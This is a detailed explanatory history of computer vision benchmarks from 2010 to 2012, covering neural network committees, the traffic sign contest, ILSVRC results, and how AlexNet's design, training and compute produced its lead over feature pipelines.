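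In the network for traffic signs, for example, the input was 48 × 48 pixels. A 7 × 7 filter fits in 42 × 42 positions, and pooling in 2 × 2 squares reduced that grid to 21 × 21. Two more rounds of filtering and pooling, with 4 × 4 filters, reduced it to 9 × 9 and then 3 × 3. The last round produced 250 of these grids, and two fully connected layers turned their 2,250 numbers into a probability for each of 43 signs.

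From 2011 the group's best results came from committees. Each of M networks gives a probability p<sub>m</sub>(c | x) that image x belongs to category c, and the committee chooses the category with the highest average:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(c\mid x)$$

Suppose three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.90, and give the remaining probability to "dog". Two of them rate "dog" as more likely, but the average for "cat" is 0.58, so the committee's answer is "cat". Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes, so the group prepared the training images differently for different networks.

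Much of the progress on MNIST came from committees of networks. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) report that their 35 networks averaged 0.44% error individually, slightly worse than the single network of 2003, and reached 0.23% only when combined.

### Small photographs, toys and Chinese characters

CIFAR-10 is closer to ILSVRC because it consists of photographs of animals and vehicles in varied poses and settings, though each photograph is only 32 × 32 pixels. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten categories. Alex Krizhevsky, later the first author of the AlexNet paper, described it in a 2009 thesis. The earliest rival results that the IDSIA group cites are from 2010.

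| Date | Method | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Yu and Zhang: local coordinate coding, a relative of LLC | 25.50% |
| 2010 | Coates and colleagues: one layer of learned features | 20.40% |
| January 2011 | Cireşan and colleagues: one convolutional network | 19.51% |
| 2011 | Coates and Ng: one layer of learned features, better encoding | 18.50% |
| February 2012 | Cireşan and colleagues: committee of 8 convolutional networks | 11.21% |

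Adam Coates and his colleagues at Stanford learned their features from patches of pixels without using labels. One of their methods was k-means, which feature pipelines used to find visual words, but they applied it to pixels instead of SIFT descriptors. The result fell between a feature pipeline and a deep network, because the features were learned but there was only one layer of them.

Until the end of 2011, this single layer was about as good as a deep network. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues took the record by less than a percentage point in January 2011 with *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, and Coates and Andrew Ng took it back by one point the same year. The February 2012 committee then cut the error by 39%. That was proportionally similar to the lead that made AlexNet famous eight months later, when its error in ILSVRC 2012 was 37% below the runner-up's.

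The four networks that Cireşan and colleagues trained on the original CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 15.9% error. That was 2.6 points better than Coates and Ng, and the committee accounts for the other 4.7 points of the improvement. Distorting the training photographs in more varied ways, by scaling, rotating and shifting them, further reduced the errors of individual networks by about 3 points.

CIFAR-10 therefore offers mixed support for an earlier acceleration. The big improvement came in 2012, before October, but it followed a large gain in 2010 and only two small ones in 2011. If anything, the improvement on CIFAR-10 looks as sudden as the one on ImageNet. There was still room for improvement. *Object Recognition Using Deep Neural Networks* (2014), a survey, lists an estimated human accuracy of 94%, or an error of 6%, apparently for this benchmark.

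The same 2012 paper covers several other benchmarks. In the table below, "best rival" means the best result the group cites from other researchers.

| Benchmark | Pictures | Categories | Committee's error | Best rival's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits | 10 | 0.23% | 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 10 | 11.21% | 18.50% |
| NORB (jittered and cluttered) | Toys on busy backgrounds | 6 | 2.70% | 5.00% |
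| CASIA, scanned | Chinese characters | 3,755 | 6.5% | 10.01% |
| CASIA, drawn from pen strokes | Chinese characters | 3,755 | 5.61% | 7.61% |

NORB contains pairs of photographs of 50 toys, taken by two cameras from many angles and in different lighting. The table overstates the committee's advantage because earlier researchers had trained on only a fifth of the available images. With the same amount of data, the committee's error was 3.57%, which is 29% lower than the best competing result rather than 46% lower.

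In January 2011, Cireşan and colleagues reported an error rate of 2.53% on NORB. NORB is a separate benchmark with different competing methods, so this figure doesn't mean that the networks got worse. The result was also less of a breakthrough, since the previous best, 2.87%, came from another neural network, and the 2.53% was an average over 100 training runs whose errors ranged from 1.72% to 3.69%. The group reached that average only by adding hand-designed filters that brought out the contrast in each image. With pixels alone, the average was 4.71%.

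CASIA, a benchmark of Chinese characters, has nearly four times as many categories as ILSVRC, so it avoids a common objection to this evidence, that the benchmarks had few categories. It also has about 940,000 training images, compared with ILSVRC's 1.2 million. All the earlier methods on CASIA began by extracting features. The network started from pixels, and its error on scanned characters was 35% lower than that of the best earlier method. But a character fills the image and has a plain background, whereas a dog in a photograph may be half hidden behind a sofa.

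### The 2011 traffic sign contest

A 2011 contest on German traffic signs gives better evidence than these published records, because the organisers kept the answers to the final test secret. The images came from road videos and showed 43 kinds of sign in varying light, some blurred or partly covered. They ranged from 15 × 15 to 222 × 193 pixels. The organisers had already cut the signs out, so programs only had to identify the type of each sign.

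More than 20 teams took part in the online first stage. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) lists the IDSIA team first with an error of 1.02%, just ahead of a convolutional network by Pierre Sermanet and LeCun with 1.03%. The best entry built on hand-designed features, a support vector machine using HOG, had an error of 2.12%. The winning entry also included a small network trained on HOG features, so it was not purely convolutional. Some teams submitted so many entries that they were in effect tuning their programs to the test images, and the organisers had to limit submissions.

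The final took place at a conference that summer and used new test images. IDSIA dropped the HOG component and used 25 convolutional networks. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, also measured how well people did on the same images.

| Entrant | Error in the final |
|---|---|
| IDSIA: committee of convolutional networks | 0.54% |
| Best person | 0.78% |
| Average of 32 people | 1.16% |
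| Sermanet and LeCun: one convolutional network | 1.69% |
| Random forest using HOG | 3.86% |
| Linear classifier using HOG | 4.32% |

The human average comes from 32 people, who each labelled about 400 images. To find a better human competitor, the organisers tested eight people on 500 other images and asked the best of them to label all 12,630 test images over several sessions. The committee made about half as many errors as the average person and about 30% fewer than the best of the eight.

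The committee's lead over the best person is less certain than it seems. Stallkamp and colleagues found it statistically significant (p = 0.014), but their test treats every image as independent. The images came in runs of 30, each run taken as the car approached one sign, so the test set contained only about 420 physical signs. A single overexposed sign caused more than 15% of the committee's errors. The committee's lead over the other programs was much larger and doesn't depend on such details.

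The size of the lead over hand-designed features is also uncertain. It was about twofold online and sevenfold in the final, though the final used different images and allowed more training data. The three entries that the organisers report for the final do not include the team from Leuven, Belgium, that came closest to the networks online, so the sevenfold lead may partly reflect who took part.

### A network for 22,000 ImageNet categories

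None of these benchmarks used photographs of ordinary size. Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford did use them in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, which they posted in December 2011 and presented at a conference in 2012. They trained a network with a billion parameters on 200 × 200 pixel frames from 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days.

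Nobody had labelled the frames. The network learned by compressing and reconstructing them. In each of three stages, training chose filters W<sub>1</sub> and reconstruction weights W<sub>2</sub> to minimise

$$\sum_i\left(\lVert W_2W_1^{T}x_i-x_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j\sqrt{\epsilon+H_j(W_1^{T}x_i)^2}\right)$$

where x<sub>i</sub> is the input. The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, H<sub>j</sub> adds up the squared responses of a group of neighbouring filters, ε is a tiny constant, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The square root makes it cheaper to concentrate the response in a few groups. If two groups have totals of 8 and 8, the penalty is 5.7, but if they have 16 and 0 it is 4. One unit in the trained network could tell faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, although answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%.

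Le and colleagues then added classifiers, adjusted the whole network using labelled ImageNet photographs, and compared its accuracy with the best earlier results. They also trained the same network without the unsupervised stage. The figures here are accuracies rather than error rates.

| ImageNet version | Best earlier result | Network from scratch | Network with unsupervised stage |
|---|---|---|---|
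| About 10,000 categories | 16.7% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| About 22,000 categories | 9.3% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

The paper's abstract calls the increase in accuracy from 9.3% to 15.8% "a leap of 70% relative improvement". The error rate fell from 90.7% to 84.2%, a relative cut of 7%, or 0.11 halvings. AlexNet's lead over the runner-up in ILSVRC 2012 was 0.68 halvings. Both measures are correct, but when a program is usually wrong, the same gain looks far larger as a relative increase in accuracy than as a relative cut in error.

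The size of the network's gain also depends on which earlier system it is compared with. With 10,000 categories, the relative gain was only 15%, over a pipeline by Jorge Sánchez and Florent Perronnin. With 22,000 categories, the network's accuracy fell by less than a fifth, whereas the best earlier result was 44% lower, at 9.3%. A different team from Sánchez and Perronnin's had produced that result with a different method, so it probably wasn't the best that a pipeline could do. The researchers who built the network also split the photographs into training and test images differently from earlier work, although they say that this makes little difference.

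The network also differed from AlexNet in that it was not convolutional: its filters could vary from one part of the image to another. It beat the pipeline on 10,000 categories only with the unsupervised stage, and the version trained from scratch scored 0.6 points below the pipeline. The IDSIA networks had not used such a stage. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, cites both the 2010 digit network and AlexNet as evidence that deep networks can learn from labelled images alone.

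### Was the turn in 2011 or 2012?

Schmidhuber's history of the field, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), dates "superhuman" computer vision to 2011 and calls the traffic sign committee the first system to achieve it in a controlled competition. He was on the winning team, so he had an interest in the earlier date, but the organisers' figures support the claim if the comparison is with the average person. The case for 2011 also rests on the records that much the same kind of network set within about two years for digits, letters, Chinese characters, toys and small photographs, often with errors a third or more below the best rival's.

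Before October 2012, no neural network had won a competition on large, varied photographs. Traffic signs are designed to be easy to tell apart, and even a simple linear classifier using HOG named more than 95% of them correctly. Schmidhuber himself describes the networks of 2011 as rivalling people in "important limited visual domains". On CIFAR-10, where the pictures were more varied, the committee of networks still made nearly twice as many errors as people were estimated to make, and cats and dogs alone accounted for 15% of its mistakes. In ILSVRC 2012, programs also had to tell breeds of dog apart.

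Small images may also have put pipelines at a disadvantage. A program that computes SIFT every three pixels gets 19,200 positions from a 480 × 360 photograph, but only about 100 from a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image. A network's win on CIFAR-10 was therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a good pipeline on a full-sized photograph.

It was also unclear whether the networks could be scaled up with a reasonable amount of computation. The January 2011 network for CIFAR-10 took about nine minutes per pass through the data. ILSVRC has 24 times as many training images, and each image would have 39 times as many pixels at 200 × 200. If training time grew in proportion to the total number of pixels, one pass would have taken nearly six days, and training required many passes. Before October 2012, the main evidence that a deep network could beat pipelines at sorting photographs of that size into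 thousands of categories came from Le and colleagues, who used 1,000 machines to gain 2.5 points over Sánchez and Perronnin.

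## What did the ImageNet contest record from 2010 to 2012?

In October 2012, in its third year, ILSVRC tested a deep convolutional network and the best feature pipelines on the same full-sized photographs. Li (2010), in *Announcing the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC2010)*, had presented the contest as a complement to PASCAL VOC, aimed at image search and automatic labelling. ImageNet (2010) called the first edition a "taster competition" alongside that year's VOC, although it had 50 times as many categories as VOC and about 74 times as many images.

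In 2011, entrants received the labelled photographs in June and the unlabelled test photographs on 31 July, and had until 20 October to submit their answers. Besides the 1.2 million training images, they had a validation set of 50,000 labelled photographs for checking their programs before submitting. Russakovsky and colleagues list only eleven teams in 2010, four in 2011 and six in 2012.

### Three years of results

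The table gives the best top-5 error of each leading team, using only the training images that the organisers supplied.

| Team | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC Labs America and partners | 28.2% | – | – |
| Xerox Research Centre Europe (XRCE) | 33.6% | 25.8% | 27.1% |
| University of Tokyo (ISI) | 44.6% | 36.0% | 26.2% |
| University of Amsterdam (UvA) | – | 31.0% | 29.6% |
| University of Oxford (VGG) | – | – | 27.0% |
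| University of Toronto (SuperVision, with AlexNet) | – | – | 16.4% |

The winning entry's error rate fell by 8.5% in relative terms from 2010 to 2011, and by 36% from 2011 to 2012. Feature pipelines contributed nothing to the second fall, since the best one in 2012, from Tokyo, had a slightly higher error rate than XRCE's winning pipeline from 2011.

The winner led by a large margin in all three years, but AlexNet's lead in 2012 was roughly twice as large as the winner's lead in either earlier year. NEC's error in 2010 was 16% below the runner-up's, XRCE's in 2011 was 17% below, and AlexNet's was 37% below.

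NEC owed its win to combining methods. The full 2010 results from ImageNet include an NEC entry with a single encoding, which had an error of 34.6% and would have lost to XRCE's Fisher vectors. With two encodings the error was 28.8%, and tuning for the top-5 score brought it down to 28.2%. One entry that year did use a neural network, but only to shrink a set of hand-designed features, and it missed the right label on 98.8% of the images. (Russakovsky and colleagues list 78.7% for this team, apparently by mistake, since another team's entry had that score.)

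By 2012 all five of AlexNet's rivals used Fisher vectors, an encoding that records how an image's local measurements differ from typical ones. The team descriptions on ImageNet's results page show that some refinements added little. Oxford's plain pipeline had an error of 27.3%, and adding object detectors and a second round of classification reduced it to 27.0%. The size of the encoding mattered far more. XRCE's error was 33.4% with about 64,000 numbers per image and 27.1% with about a million. The three best pipelines finished within one percentage point of one another, which suggests that their shared method limited them more than any team's particular choices did.

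### Why AlexNet has two error rates

Accounts of the 2012 contest give AlexNet's error as either 16.4% or 15.3%, which are the official scores of two different entries. SuperVision trained the networks behind the 16.4% entry only on the supplied images. For the 15.3% entry, it also used the autumn 2011 release of ImageNet, the much larger collection from which the organisers had drawn the contest's training images. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that the collection had over 15 million photographs in roughly 22,000 categories.

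The abstract of their paper compares the 15.3% error rate with the runner-up's 26.2%, which is slightly unfair to the runner-up because it did not have the extra photographs. Those photographs lowered the error rate by 1.1 points, about a tenth of the 10.9-point gap. The right figure for comparing methods is 16.4%, the error rate without the extra photographs.

### How much could be chance?

Chance has a small effect on these scores. The table gives the 99.9% confidence intervals that Russakovsky and colleagues calculated for the leading 2012 entries by redrawing the test set at random.

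| 2012 entry | Top-5 error | 99.9% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVision, extra data | 15.32% | 14.94–15.69% |
| SuperVision, supplied data | 16.42% | 16.04–16.80% |
| ISI | 26.17% | 25.71–26.65% |
| VGG | 26.98% | 26.53–27.43% |
| XRCE | 27.06% | 26.60–27.52% |

A standard formula gives almost the same answer. For an error rate p on N images, the interval is roughly

$$p \pm 3.29\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

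For SuperVision's 16.42%, the interval is 0.39 points either way. The published intervals start in 2012, but the formula also works for earlier years and gives XRCE's 2011 result an interval of about 25.3% to 26.3%, which overlaps with ISI's for 2012. The scores of the best pipelines from the two years are therefore too close to show that pipelines got worse.

### Were the tests equally hard?

The changes to the test are a bigger problem than chance. In 2011 the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories because they had added a task that required entrants to locate objects, and categories such as "New Zealand beach" have no clear outline. In 2012 they replaced another 90 categories with dog breeds for a separate task, announced by ImageNet (2012), on telling 120 breeds apart. Only 639 categories appeared in every contest from 2010 to 2014.

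Russakovsky and colleagues consider the years comparable because the numbers of categories and images stayed about the same. But replacing 90 ordinary categories with dogs probably made the 2012 test harder, especially since a program now had to choose among four times as many breeds. According to ImageNet's slides on the 2010 contest, the average error across all entries was 62% for the 31 dog categories, compared with 46% for vehicles and 35% for geological formations, the easiest group.

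Two teams that entered in both years give a rough idea of how much harder the 2012 test was. XRCE reported that its new training method improved validation results by about 2%, yet its contest error rose from 25.8% to 27.1%. Amsterdam reported a validation error about 8% lower than its 2011 system's, but its contest error fell by only 5%. If XRCE meant percentage points and Amsterdam meant a relative cut, their old systems would have had errors of about 29% and 32% on the 2012 test, or 3 points and 1 point more than in 2011. On that basis, Tokyo's 26.2% error would have been 23% to 25% on the 2011 test. Pipelines therefore probably improved slightly in 2012, but the change of categories hid the improvement. This estimate relies on the teams' own brief descriptions and assumes that nothing else in their systems changed.

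The 90 new dog categories cannot explain AlexNet's result. If they made the test harder, the fall in error from 25.8% to 16.4% would, if anything, understate the improvement. If they made it easier, they could account for at most 9 points of the 9.4-point fall, because they held only 9% of the test images. This limit assumes that the other 910 categories were equally hard in both years, and reaching it would require the 2011 winner to have missed every image in the 90 categories they replaced and AlexNet to have recognised every dog. AlexNet's lead in 2012 did not depend on a few favourable categories either, since ImageNet's analysis of the contest found that it beat ISI on nearly all of them.

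### The same photographs for every method

The cleanest comparison uses the 2010 test images. The organisers later released the labels for these images, so researchers could test new methods on the same photographs used to score the first entrants. Krizhevsky and colleagues compare their network with two pipelines on this set.

| Method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| NEC's winning pipeline of 2010 | 47.1% | 28.2% |
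| A later pipeline using Fisher vectors | 45.7% | 25.7% |
| AlexNet | 37.5% | 17.0% |

The top-5 figures are very close to the winning scores of the three contests. Better pipelines reduced the error by 2.5 points, and AlexNet reduced it by another 8.7. XRCE, which also used Fisher vectors, won in 2011 with 25.8%, almost the same as the later pipeline's 25.7%. If the two systems were about equally good, the 321 new categories that year made the test little harder or easier.

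The error rate with Fisher vectors alone fell faster than the winning error rate did. XRCE's error on these photographs was 33.6% in 2010, and the later pipeline's was 25.7%, a relative cut of 24%. Much of that improvement only closed the gap with NEC's combination of encodings, so it doesn't appear in the record of best results.

AlexNet also stands out more in top-1 error than in top-5 error. Its gain over the later pipeline was nearly 6 times the pipeline's gain over NEC in top-1 error, compared with 3.5 times in top-5 error.

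When labels are public, researchers can adjust a program until it does well on those particular images. Krizhevsky and colleagues ran most of their experiments on this version of the dataset because its labels were available. But their contest entry had an error of 16.4% on photographs whose labels they could not see, so such tuning can't account for much of the lead. The two AlexNet figures aren't precisely comparable, because SuperVision seems to have averaged several networks to reach 16.4%. The contest entry's file name contains five numbers that look like the labels of separate networks.

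The 18.9% top-5 error in the abstract on the conference's web page is probably out of date. The paper by Krizhevsky and colleagues gives 17.0%. The web abstract also lists 500,000 neurons in the network, compared with 650,000 in the paper, so it may describe an earlier version. Even 18.9% would be about a quarter lower than the later pipeline's error.

### Finding the object as well as naming it

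The task that ILSVRC added in 2011, single-object localization, required a box around the object as well as its name. A program gave five labels for each image, each with one box. For guess j on image i, with label c<sub>ij</sub> and box b<sub>ij</sub>, the error is

$$d_{ij}=\max\Big(d(c_{ij},C_i),\;\min_k d(b_{ij},B_{ik})\Big)$$

The first term is 0 if the label is right and 1 if it is wrong. The second is 0 if the box overlaps any of the true boxes B<sub>ik</sub> enough to meet the 50% rule used in VOC detection, and 1 otherwise. As in classification, the guess with the lowest error decides the score. If one guess has the right label and a bad box, and another has a good box and the wrong label, both guesses have an error of 1 and the image counts as a mistake.

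| Year | Team | Localization error | Classification error | Share of correctly named images also located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | UvA | 42.5% | 31.0% | 83% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 56.5% | 25.8% | 59% |
| 2012 | SuperVision | 34.2% | 16.4% | 79% |
| 2012 | VGG | 50.0% | 27.0% | 68% |
| 2012 | ISI | 53.6% | 26.2% | 63% |

AlexNet's lead over Oxford in this task was almost 16 points, larger than its lead in classification, but the competition was weaker. Amsterdam, the 2011 winner, did not enter this task in 2012, and no pipeline that did came close to its 42.5% error rate. AlexNet improved on that score by 8.3 points, or 20% in relative terms. The conditions had also become somewhat easier. The organisers supplied boxes for about 40% of the training images, up from 25%, and from 2012 they discarded the 3.5% of images in which separate objects were too hard to box, such as a bunch of bananas.

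The last column divides the share of images that each team both named and located correctly by the share that it named correctly. It is approximate because a team's best entries for the two tasks could use different labels. By this measure, AlexNet was no better than Amsterdam's 2011 system at placing boxes around objects it had named correctly, so its improvement on that system came from naming more objects correctly. Better naming explains only part of its lead over Oxford. If AlexNet had located 68% of the objects it named correctly, as Oxford did, its localization error would have been about 43%, and its lead about 7 points instead of 16. Russakovsky and colleagues describe AlexNet's method of locating objects as weaker than those of its 2012 rivals, but it placed boxes more successfully than they did.

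The 2012 localization result also has two versions, 34.2% with the supplied training images and 33.5% with the extra ones. Russakovsky and colleagues use 33.5% to calculate progress from 2012 to 2014, although they say in the same passage that they consider only teams that used the supplied data. The starting point consistent with that restriction is 34.2%.

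## What made the 2012 network so much better?

On the 2010 test photographs, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for a good pipeline using Fisher vectors. The Toronto team had either found a better method or been the first to run a known one with enough labelled photographs and computing power.

### From pixels to a label

Krizhevsky and colleagues shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 256 pixels, kept the central 256 × 256 square, and subtracted the average of the training images. The network took in squares of 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers.

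The first five layers are convolutional. Each one slides a set of filters over its input I. If F<sub>k</sub> is the k-th filter, b<sub>k</sub> a constant that belongs to it, and s the number of pixels it moves at each step, its response at position (x, y) is

$$a_k(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\;b_k+\sum_{i,j,c}F_k(i,j,c)\,I(sx+i,\,sy+j,\,c)\Big)$$

where c runs over the colours, or in later layers over the filters of the layer before. Take a tiny grey image with a bright vertical line, a 2 × 2 filter that subtracts the left column from the right, a step of one pixel and b<sub>k</sub> = 0. Before the comparison with zero, the responses are

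$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&5&0\\0&0&5&0\\0&0&5&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\ \text{filtered by}\ \begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\ \rightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}0&10&-10\\0&10&-10\\0&5&-5\end{pmatrix}$$

In the top row, the first position covers only zeros. The second covers the left edge of the line and gives −0 + 5 − 0 + 5 = 10. The third covers the right edge and gives −10. Taking the maximum with zero then removes the negative responses, so this filter detects only left edges.

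That last operation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Older networks typically used a curve such as tanh, which flattens for large inputs. Training uses the curve's slope to adjust the filter, and at an input of 3 the slope is about 0.01, so the filter barely changes. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for every positive input. In a test on CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than the same network with tanh.

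After the first two layers comes local response normalisation, which weakens a response when neighbouring filters also respond strongly at the same place:

$$b_i=\frac{a_i}{\big(2+0.0001\sum_j a_j^2\big)^{0.75}}$$

The sum covers the filter itself and two neighbours on each side. A response of 100 becomes 44 if the four neighbours are at zero, and 23 if they are also at 100.

Max-pooling follows the first, second and fifth layers. AlexNet's pooling squares are three positions wide but only two apart, so they overlap. In the small example, one such square covers the whole 3 × 3 grid and outputs a single number, 10.

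| Layer | Size | Output grid | Adjustable numbers (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 96 filters, 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 | 0.03 |
| Convolutional 2 | 256 filters, 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 | 0.3 |
| Convolutional 3 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 | 0.9 |
| Convolutional 4 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 | 0.7 |
| Convolutional 5 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 | 0.4 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 units | – | 37.8 |
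| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 units | – | 16.8 |
| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 units | – | 4.1 |

The last column follows from the layer sizes. In a fully connected layer, every unit has a separate weight for every number in the layer before, so the three fully connected layers hold 96% of the adjustable numbers. The convolutional layers hold only 4% but account for about nine-tenths of the calculation, because they reuse each filter at hundreds or thousands of positions.

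The last layer gives each category a score z<sub>c</sub>, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If three categories have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program guesses the five most probable categories.

### Training without memorising

All the filters began as random noise, according to the contest slides by Krizhevsky and colleagues. In each of many training steps, the program ran 128 labelled photographs through the network, calculated how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the probability of the right labels, and adjusted all the numbers slightly to raise that probability.

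A network this large could have memorised its training set. It had 60 million adjustable numbers, while the 1.2 million training labels supplied about 12 million bits of information, since choosing one label out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. The team used two main methods to guard against memorisation.

The first technique was augmentation, which means altering the training photographs without making their labels wrong. The program trained on random 224 × 224 patches of each 256 × 256 image and on their mirror images, which multiplied the number of training examples by 2,048, though many were nearly identical. It also imitated changes in lighting by randomly shifting the colours of each photograph along the directions in which colours vary most across ImageNet. An ordinary processor prepared the altered images while the graphics cards worked on the previous batch, so augmentation added no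 training time. Without the patches, the team would have had to use a much smaller network.

The second defence was dropout. At each training step, the program set each unit's output in the first two fully connected layers to zero with probability one half, so no unit could depend on any particular other unit. For testing, the program kept all the units and halved their outputs. If four units output 1, 2, 3 and 4, the next layer receives a total of 5 on average during training, and half of 10, also 5, during testing. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

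*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (July 2012), which introduced dropout, describes an ImageNet network with five convolutional and two large fully connected layers. For the comparison without dropout, the researchers left out the two fully connected layers because they caused serious overfitting. The corresponding layers in AlexNet held most of its adjustable parameters, which indicates how much AlexNet depended on dropout.

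Training took five to six days on two NVIDIA GTX 580 graphics cards, a consumer model with 3 gigabytes of memory. The network was too big for one card, so each card held half of the filters, and the two exchanged results only at certain layers. This is why the second-layer filters in the table cover 48 of the first layer's 96 filters. The training photographs took up 27 gigabytes as ordinary image files, compared with roughly 1.5 terabytes for their uncompressed Fisher vectors.

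The final training run was one of many. According to the University of Toronto article *Neural net behind Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize to be preserved*, Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it. At five and a half days per run, about 66 runs fit in a year if done one after another. If tanh had made every run six times longer, only 11 would have fit.

### What each part contributed

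Krizhevsky and colleagues measured several parts of the design by comparing networks with and without them.

| Part of the design | Cut in top-1 error (points) | Cut in top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many filters in most convolutional layers, using two cards | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Local response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Random colour changes | more than 1 | not stated |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |

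The three top-5 gains add up to 2.7 points, less than a third of AlexNet's 8.7-point lead over the Fisher-vector pipeline. Separate gains need not add up exactly, but a network without these three refinements would probably still have won easily. Depth also mattered, since removing any one convolutional layer made the results worse, even though each has less than 2% of the network's parameters.

The table omits the parts that probably mattered most. Krizhevsky and colleagues rank the ReLU first among the architecture's unusual features, but the benefit they measured was faster training. They say random patches and dropout prevented "substantial overfitting". These techniques made it possible to train a large network at all, so their contribution can't be neatly separated from that of the network's size.

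Averaging several networks was not decisive either. A single network achieved the 17.0% error on the 2010 photographs, although the program averaged its predictions over ten patches of each test image. The 16.4% contest entry probably averaged five networks, but it was tested on different photographs, so the 0.6-point difference doesn't measure the gain from averaging. In *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014), Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues report a 16.7% error on the 2012 data for CNN-F, a single network much like AlexNet. They describe this as better than the original AlexNet's error in a comparable configuration. A single AlexNet therefore did somewhat worse than 16.7%, but far better than the runner-up.

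### Fourteen years of growth

AlexNet's closest ancestor is the convolutional network that LeCun and colleagues used for handwritten digits in 1998. *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019), a survey, calls AlexNet's architecture the same as LeCun's "but much bigger". That is roughly right about the arrangement of layers, but it omits the ReLUs, normalisation and dropout that the survey describes later.

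*A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) counts five layers in the older design and eight in AlexNet, and blames hardware for keeping networks small in the early 2000s. The data grew much more than the depth. ILSVRC had 20 times as many training images as MNIST and 100 times as many categories. Each input to AlexNet also contained 192 times as many numbers as an MNIST digit. (*Learning to Play* (2026) gives the training set as 14 million images, but that is close to the size of the whole ImageNet collection.)

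Training computation grew most of all. It can be estimated from the 630 million connections listed on the team's slides. Each connection requires one multiplication and one addition per image, and calculating the adjustments takes about twice as much work again, which makes six operations per connection. For about 90 passes through 1.2 million images, the total is

$$6\times(6.3\times10^{8})\times(1.2\times10^{6})\times 90\approx 4\times10^{17}$$

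Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected estimates of the number of operations used to train 123 milestone systems. They found that this number doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. Extending their pre-2010 trend line back to 1998 gives about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations for a typical system of that year, so AlexNet used something like 200,000 times as many.

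AlexNet also used more computation than the trend of its own time. The trend lines that Sevilla and colleagues fit from September 2012 onwards start at 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations with every system included, and at 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> without the exceptionally large ones that appeared from 2015. AlexNet used 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>, five to ten times more, which put it 13 to 19 months ahead at one doubling every 5.7 months. If the slower trend from before 2010 had continued, AlexNet would have been several hundred times above it.

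These figures are rough, since Sevilla and colleagues expect most of their estimates to be accurate only within a factor of two, and individual systems are scattered widely around the trend lines. They see no noticeable jump in computation at the start of the deep learning era, and their results barely change whether they date that start to 2010 or 2012. They prefer 2010, partly because researchers had already trained large networks on graphics processors, including one with 100 million adjustable numbers in 2009. AlexNet was thus an unusually large project at a time when the computation used for training was already growing faster than before.

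Better chips alone also cannot explain a doubling time of six months, since chip performance doubled about every two years. Researchers must have been using more processors, running them for longer, or switching to processors better suited to their calculations. The Toronto team used two graphics cards for less than a week, which many university laboratories could have afforded.

More computation did not guarantee a better network. Le and colleagues had used 1,000 machines to beat a good pipeline by only 2.5 points. *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost* (2014) presented a network that needed 40% less computation than AlexNet and had a top-5 error of 11.8%, which was 4.2 points lower. The improvement came mainly from rearranging the layers. AlexNet therefore won by a wide margin even though its arrangement of layers was far from the best use of its computing power.

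### Giving pipelines the same advantages

AlexNet used data augmentation and colour images, while many pipelines used neither. Some of its lead could have come from these additions, which a pipeline could also adopt. In 2014, Ken Chatfield and colleagues tested this possibility on the VOC 2007 photographs, continuing a comparison of encodings that he and others had published in 2011. The researchers belonged to the Oxford group that had entered a Fisher-vector pipeline in ILSVRC 2012, so they knew how to get good results from one.

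They trained convolutional networks on the ILSVRC 2012 photographs, removed the final layer, and used the 4,096 outputs of the layer before it to describe each VOC photograph. A linear support vector machine then learned the 20 VOC categories from these descriptions, as it did from Fisher vectors. For augmentation, they took five patches from each photograph and mirrored them, which gave ten versions. CNN-M, in the table, is somewhat more accurate than CNN-F, which resembles AlexNet.

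| Description of the photograph | mAP without augmentation | mAP with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (512 clouds) | 65.4% | 68.0% |
| CNN-M | 77.0% | 79.9% |
| Lead of the network (points) | 11.6 | 11.9 |

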